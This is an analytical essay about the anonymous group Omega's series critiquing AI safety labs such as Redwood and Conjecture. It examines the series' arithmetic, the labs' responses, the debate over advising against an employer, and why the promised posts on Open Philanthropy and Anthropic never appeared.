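Omega also argued that any organization of this size should have produced results by now. At a generous $300,000 per employee per year, they wrote, $10 million pays for 33 person-years of work, "more than enough to test out a variety of approaches". In their view, if that work did not produce a major success, the organization had either expanded too fast on an unproven agenda or tried several approaches that all failed.

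The division is correct, but it measures what the money could buy, and Conjecture had not yet had time to spend it all. The company had 4 employees in late 2021 and at least 22 by June 2023, most of whom joined in 2022. Omega estimated that about a third of them worked on products. Marius believed that only about eight people had contributed to the public research, not all of them full-time. Omega dated the agenda behind most of that research to between March and November 2022. The table is based on the assumption that staff numbers rose steadily through 2022 and then stayed at 22.

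| What is counted | Person-years |
|---|---|
| $10 million at $300,000 each | 33 |
| All Conjecture staff up to the evaluation | about 23 |
| The same, less a third for products | about 15 |
| Eight researchers, March to November 2022 | 6 at most |
| Redwood's research staff over two years | 12 to 30 |

These figures are rough, and the one for the eight researchers leaves out anything Conjecture kept secret. Still, the public research that Omega judged may represent less than a fifth of the effort their calculation implies. The last row, which uses Omega's own count of 6 to 15 researchers at Redwood, also weakens their claim that Redwood had done better with similar resources, because Redwood had probably put in more research time even if the budgets were similar.

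Omega's other criticism, that Conjecture had expanded too fast, does not depend on this arithmetic. A company takes a risk if it grows from 4 people to 22 before it has a convincing research direction, however much money it has left.

### Critique or evaluation

Omega defended their negative slant by saying that organizations already advertise their own strengths. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but not to give them extra weight in the verdict. Pablo, a reader, objected to this deliberate counterbalancing. It leads readers who already discount a lab's publicity to correct for the same bias twice.

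The commenter who had asked for evaluations instead of critiques also worried about the effect on the community. They wrote that knowing an anonymous group was trying to find fault made effective altruism feel hostile and made them less willing to take part.

Conjecture complained more specifically that the draft said nothing positive about Leahy and presented mistakes he had publicly admitted as "low-integrity" behavior. It also said that Omega called his release of AI models rash while conceding elsewhere that his arguments for releasing them were plausible. Omega changed all three passages, and said they added the paragraph describing Leahy as highly driven and willing to change his mind on safety because of this feedback. Reviewing the draft therefore improved the critique, but it also showed that Omega had been ready to assess Leahy's character without mentioning strengths they recognized.

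Omega refused Conjecture's larger request, which was to rewrite the post as questions and answers, or at least with more balance. Conjecture had said it would respond in detail only if they rewrote it. It also offered a public debate, which Omega said they had no capacity for, and proposed a questionnaire for all AI organizations.

Omega's main complaint about Conjecture's new research direction, an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, was that too little information was available, yet Conjecture had offered to discuss it. An evaluator should not let its subject choose the format, but Omega could, with little effort, have sent a short list of written questions and published them with the answers or a note that none had come. Conjecture was not very forthcoming either. Omega later added links to questions about the plan that several people had asked in public and that Conjecture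 had not addressed.

*Against anonymous hit pieces*, the post that proposed a panel to vet the authors, also accused Omega of mixing facts with subjective judgments and "gossip and slander". Omega told Marius that they had tried to keep facts, observations and opinions apart, with a factual section on the company, then the criticisms, then their overall views. The first and last parts do keep them apart, but the criticisms in between, where the serious allegations are, contain all three, often in the same paragraph.

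### Advice against an employer

The Conjecture post originally included the line "We would advise against working at Conjecture". Marius thought such advice required extremely strong evidence. Rohin disagreed and said he had privately given similar advice on less evidence than Omega had collected. Marius replied that a public post reaches far more people, who know far less of the context.

Rohin then argued that nobody would call it irresponsible to publicly recommend working at Conjecture without giving details, and asked why the opposite advice should need so much more proof. He saw two arguments for making it harder to advise against an employer: new organizations need people willing to take a chance on them, and recommendations keep a community motivated. But he gave more weight to incentives. Every organization recommends itself, while people who warn against one usually gain nothing.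 Organizations also point out errors in warnings about them, but nobody does this for praise. He concluded that warnings should need less proof than recommendations, which in practice need almost none.

Marius changed his mind on the main point and called the change substantial. He now thought that the two kinds of advice should face the same burden, with caveats on both, and that Omega's advice had been appropriate but badly worded.

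A low burden of proof is easier to defend when the accused organization can and does reply. Rohin's argument depends partly on the organization correcting the errors, but Conjecture had declined to go through the post line by line. Marius and several current and former employees did some of that work instead, but they could not answer questions about the company's finances or its talks with investors.

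Another commenter, Bruce, asked whom the advice was for, and whether someone should turn down Conjecture if their only alternative was independent research. Omega had not said. Within days they rewrote the recommendation to make clearer whom it applied to, though their opinion of the company had hardly changed. They now ranked most other AI safety organizations above Conjecture, but said it could be the best choice for a few people who like its current approach, need little mentoring and could resist pressure to make AI more capable. They were "somewhat ambivalent" about the choice between Conjecture and independent research. The new headline is close to wording that Marius had suggested.

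### What the labs conceded

Both labs largely agreed with Omega on the criterion that mattered most to Omega. Conjecture replied that its research output was weak and that it had already said so publicly. Thomas wrote that Redwood's rate of output was too low and that its most important error had been trying to grow too quickly. Ajeya Cotra and a colleague at Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. He felt bad that the expansion had contributed to some employees' unexpectedly bad experiences, and he acknowledged that the leadership was inexperienced in management.

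Thomas's concessions support Omega better than anything from their anonymous sources, because he had good reason to defend Redwood's record. He adapted his reply from notes he had made over the previous few months, so he was probably not just giving way to public pressure. One commenter, however, was surprised that he said nothing about the shortage of senior researchers, the lack of contact with the wider field or the conflicts of interest, even though he had seen the draft in advance.

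Thomas also disputed Omega's choice of Redwood's best work. He considered causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network is doing, substantially more important than the paper Omega had used. In a footnote, Omega agreed that causal scrubbing was more novel and addressed an important problem, but doubted how workable a solution it would provide. They did not change the comparison with the two outside papers, so their main test of Redwood's quality still uses a paper that Redwood did not consider its best.

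## The posts that were promised and how the series stopped

During 2023, Omega announced in several places that they planned at least two more long posts, one on Constellation and Open Philanthropy and one on Anthropic, but they published neither.

| When | Where | What Omega announced |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Redwood post | Criticisms of Constellation and Open Philanthropy in a follow-up post |
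| Soon after | Comments on the Redwood post | A Constellation post, with a draft for Redwood to check beforehand |
| About 29 May | Quick take on the EA Forum | Conjecture in two weeks, then Anthropic |
| About 2 June | Quick take on LessWrong | Conjecture in ten days, then Anthropic |
| 12 June | Conjecture post, in three passages | A post on Anthropic |
| Mid-June | Reflections on the Conjecture post | Anthropic next, with substantively different criticisms |

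The dates of the two quick takes are estimates, counted back from the day the Conjecture post came out. By then, the Constellation post no longer had its earlier place in the publication order, and Omega did not explain why.

### The post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy

Omega had already made part of the argument in comments on the Redwood post. It thought Open Philanthropy should have spent less on Redwood, given young organizations smaller grants until they had a track record, and supported a wider range of research agendas. It named several labs and academic groups that it believed could use more money. One author suggested one-year grants of about $100,000 each to 20 early-career researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, with larger grants for those who did well. The first round would have cost about $2 million, a tenth of what Open Philanthropy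 gave Redwood.

Omega also had "some concerns" about how Open Philanthropy decided which agendas to support, but saved them for the Constellation post. Readers therefore learned what Omega wanted the funder to do differently, but not what Omega thought was wrong with how it made decisions.

The promised follow-up also gave other people a reason to wait. Bill, a commenter who helped run Constellation, wrote that it might make sense to respond once the more specific post arrived. In the meantime, he said that Constellation cared about being welcoming, and he invited people to email him feedback. Jacob Steinhardt, who thought Open Philanthropy had passed over some deserving academics, also suggested leaving the wider question for the post on the funder.

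This was hard on Constellation. Omega had reported that five to ten people, two or three of them Constellation members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, in the office and outside it. The woman from ARC Evals who had defended the office said this was not her experience. Omega never published the fuller account that might have shown how serious the problem was, and the occasion Bill was waiting for to respond didn't come.

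### What Omega had said about Anthropic

In the Conjecture part of *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Omega called OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world" but was uncertain about Anthropic. They thought Anthropic had "undoubtedly contributed to race dynamics", the competitive pressure on AI companies to build more powerful systems quickly, though less than OpenAI had. They also credited it with substantial safety research. In a comment, Omega said they had been impressed by Anthropic's work on constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and by its study of superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

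Omega mainly worried that organizations that present themselves as focused on safety often advance AI capabilities much more than safety. They considered OpenAI the worst case and were "also concerned about Anthropic". They thought Conjecture posed a much smaller risk of speeding up the AI race than Anthropic, which was larger, growing faster and more successful at selling its products.

Their practical advice was more favorable. They listed Anthropic's alignment team as a probably better option for someone with an offer from Conjecture, but did not generally recommend Anthropic's capabilities teams. They noted that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. It also reportedly had a committee of outsiders who could change its board. Omega had too little information to say whether this was better than OpenAI's structure,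 but they preferred both to an ordinary company's. They wanted EA funders to hold Conjecture's governance to at least the same standard.

Conjecture objected that Omega was "pointing the finger in the wrong direction" on the race. It said that Anthropic's latest pitch deck described plans to train a language model orders of magnitude larger than its competitors', and that Anthropic predicted there that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Conjecture added that none of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, yet Omega recommended all three as employers.

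Omega replied, correctly, that problems at other labs did not erase their concerns about Conjecture, and said the Anthropic post would cover some of their worries about EA support for such companies. But Omega's career advice placed teams at Anthropic above Conjecture without an evaluation of Anthropic that readers could check, so the missing post weakens the Conjecture evaluation too.

After readers complained about the tone of the Conjecture post, Omega said the organizations "next on our list" would get a more even mix of praise and criticism. The series ended with the Conjecture post, its harshest, so readers never saw whether the later evaluations would be more balanced.

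### The last entries and the "short break"

The last post in the series was its introduction, published on 18 July 2023. The two evaluations had come out 73 days apart, so at the same pace the Anthropic post would have appeared in late August. In January 2025 the newest item on Omega's EA Forum account was still a message telling JWS, the reader who had asked for a "Post 0", that the introduction was up. In May 2026 the LessWrong account listed only the two evaluations and the introduction, and its description still had Omega's original wording, "We are writing a series of posts critiquing prominent AI safety labs". Neither account showed a later evaluation or a statement that the series was over.

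The nearest thing to such a statement is a quick take in which the main writer mentioned "taking a short break from writing criticisms". Omega probably posted it by 12 June, while the series was still running, because the EA Forum account lists comments from newest to oldest and this one comes just below that day's announcement that the Conjecture post was live. The writer seems to have taken the break around the time Omega finished the Conjecture draft, and then returned to answer comments, plan the Anthropic post and publish the introduction. If so, the response to the Conjecture post cannot have caused the break, although it may have contributed to the later silence.

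In the same note, the writer offered to share lessons for others who wanted to write critiques, such as how to get feedback and handle anonymity. One reader asked to see them. The reflections in mid-June covered some of this, but Omega did not publish a fuller guide.

Someone at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, replied to the note. Manifund was considering a funding request from Apollo Research, a new AI safety organization, and wanted Omega's opinion. The commenter knew that Apollo was far below the $10 million threshold but thought it could become a major lab. Omega did not answer in the thread.

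This request points to a weakness in the threshold. Omega had argued that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood too much money before the lab had a track record, but considering only well-funded organizations rules out an evaluation at that early stage. Manifund asked before making its funding decision, when an assessment could have affected it. Omega had a reason to refuse, since they had said they would not put a small organization through the same scrutiny, but a private opinion or a short list of questions might still have been useful.

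Another reader later wrote that they loved the series and were sorry Omega had not continued it. They found the amount of insider information and the number of conflicts of interest in AI safety "mind boggling" and wanted more informed reporting of this kind.

### Too little time and too few experts

Omega estimated that the authors spent a combined total of at least 50 hours on the Redwood post, which came out a few days late because they were busy. They later said this was probably an underestimate and that they had spent at least 10 more hours on replies. The Conjecture post took "many weekends", plus several hours answering comments in the week it came out. The authors worked unpaid, alongside other projects.

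The technical co-author had the least time for the series because they had other valuable things to do. The main writer had ideas for many more posts, but a lot of the criticisms needed someone more technical to develop them. Omega looked for another expert who had more time, cared about the effect of detailed critiques on the field, and could be trusted to know who the authors were. The main writer found it hard to recruit people for unpaid, anonymous work that could attract "a lot of pushback".

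The shortage had already affected the Conjecture post. The main writer said some parts were initially thin because the technical author had little time and did not think more detail was critical. Omega added more explicit comparisons with other employers only after readers objected.

Most of the improvements Omega planned, including a wider review of drafts, would have taken still more time. Omega hoped Anthropic would engage more than Conjecture had, but expected that confidentiality agreements might limit what Anthropic's staff could say. The main writer also wanted to anticipate how readers might react badly to the post. To save time, Omega planned to hire a copyeditor and asked for volunteers to edit, check facts and supply the best counterarguments.

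At least one reader, whom Omega called Oli, offered to give feedback on future posts and help with the project, and Omega said they would follow up privately. But editors and reviewers could not replace a technical author, especially for a critique of Anthropic, which had produced far more research than Omega credited to Conjecture.

### Votes and reactions

The series attracted much less support on LessWrong than on the EA Forum. Omega noticed the low karma there and suggested that posting the Redwood evaluation late might explain it. That may be right for Redwood, since many interested readers had probably already seen the original or the linkpost, but it does not explain the low karma of the Conjecture post, which Omega published on both sites on the same day. The LessWrong copy of that post had 14 points in April 2024, and Omega's whole LessWrong account had 38 karma in May 2026.

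The discussion was on the EA Forum, where the Redwood post drew 91 comments. The LessWrong copy of the Conjecture post began with a link to the original and a warning that its internal links also led there, because Omega had not had time to update them. Some LessWrong readers may have followed those links and voted on the EA Forum instead, so the low LessWrong scores are weak evidence that readers there thought the posts were bad.

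The main writer was much more troubled by the comments than by the votes. The writer had expected a milder response to the Conjecture post, found the following days "pretty tough" and was sad that Conjecture had not engaged more. Several readers replied kindly, including one who asked Omega to keep writing and hoped future feedback would be "less sharp", and another who advised the writer not to take the negative comments too seriously. JWS apologized for anything unfair they had done to add to the writer's distress, and looked forward to the next post. The writer did not mention giving up, and the same reflections include plans for the Anthropic post.

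### An explanation from someone else

More than a year later, an EA Forum user offered a reason for the silence in a discussion of Elmore (2024), *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, which argued that the movement protects critics and punishes people who try to get things done. Elmore thought criticism should have to justify itself, because it takes time to answer, hurts people and can distract them from better work. One commenter objected that the movement has no peer reviewers or fact-checkers and relies on critical readers to catch false claims.

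Lorenzo Buonanno, a Forum moderator writing in a personal capacity, replied that higher standards for criticism would encourage more of it. He gave Omega as his first example, saying they had stopped writing their critiques partly because their own critics had "assumed bad faith". He linked to the main writer's account of those difficult days in June 2023. The comment was popular, scoring about 160.

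The link supports only part of what Buonanno wrote. The writer said that some commenters seemed to suspect deception, but did not say this was a reason to stop, and Omega published the introduction a month later. Buonanno may have known more, since he had followed the series closely enough to post the moderators' notice on the Redwood evaluation, but he gave no other source. Judging by the votes, many readers liked his argument about the tone of the Forum, but few of them could have known why Omega had stopped.

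The shortage of technical help is at least as good an explanation as the hostile comments. Omega was already asking for help to publish faster before the Conjecture post came out, so the problem began before those comments. Afterwards Omega still wrote the introduction, which needed little new research, but not the Anthropic evaluation, which needed a lot. The comments could also have worsened the shortage by giving experts who saw them less reason to volunteer.

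Omega's experience also counts against Elmore's claim that "the only truly safe position in EA/rationality is as a gadfly". Omega had acted as a gadfly, given up any credit for it and still found the response painful. A commenter called sapphire made a claim that fits the series better, that people criticize the powerful too little and everyone else too much. As an example of powerful people with conflicts of interest, sapphire noted that Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to the sister of one of Anthropic's founders.

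By that standard, the two unwritten posts were the more important ones. Redwood and Conjecture were prominent, but Open Philanthropy funded much of the field and Anthropic was becoming one of its largest employers. Nothing Omega wrote suggests that the series ended because they were afraid to criticize such influential organizations. They did fear retaliation, but they had published despite that fear before.
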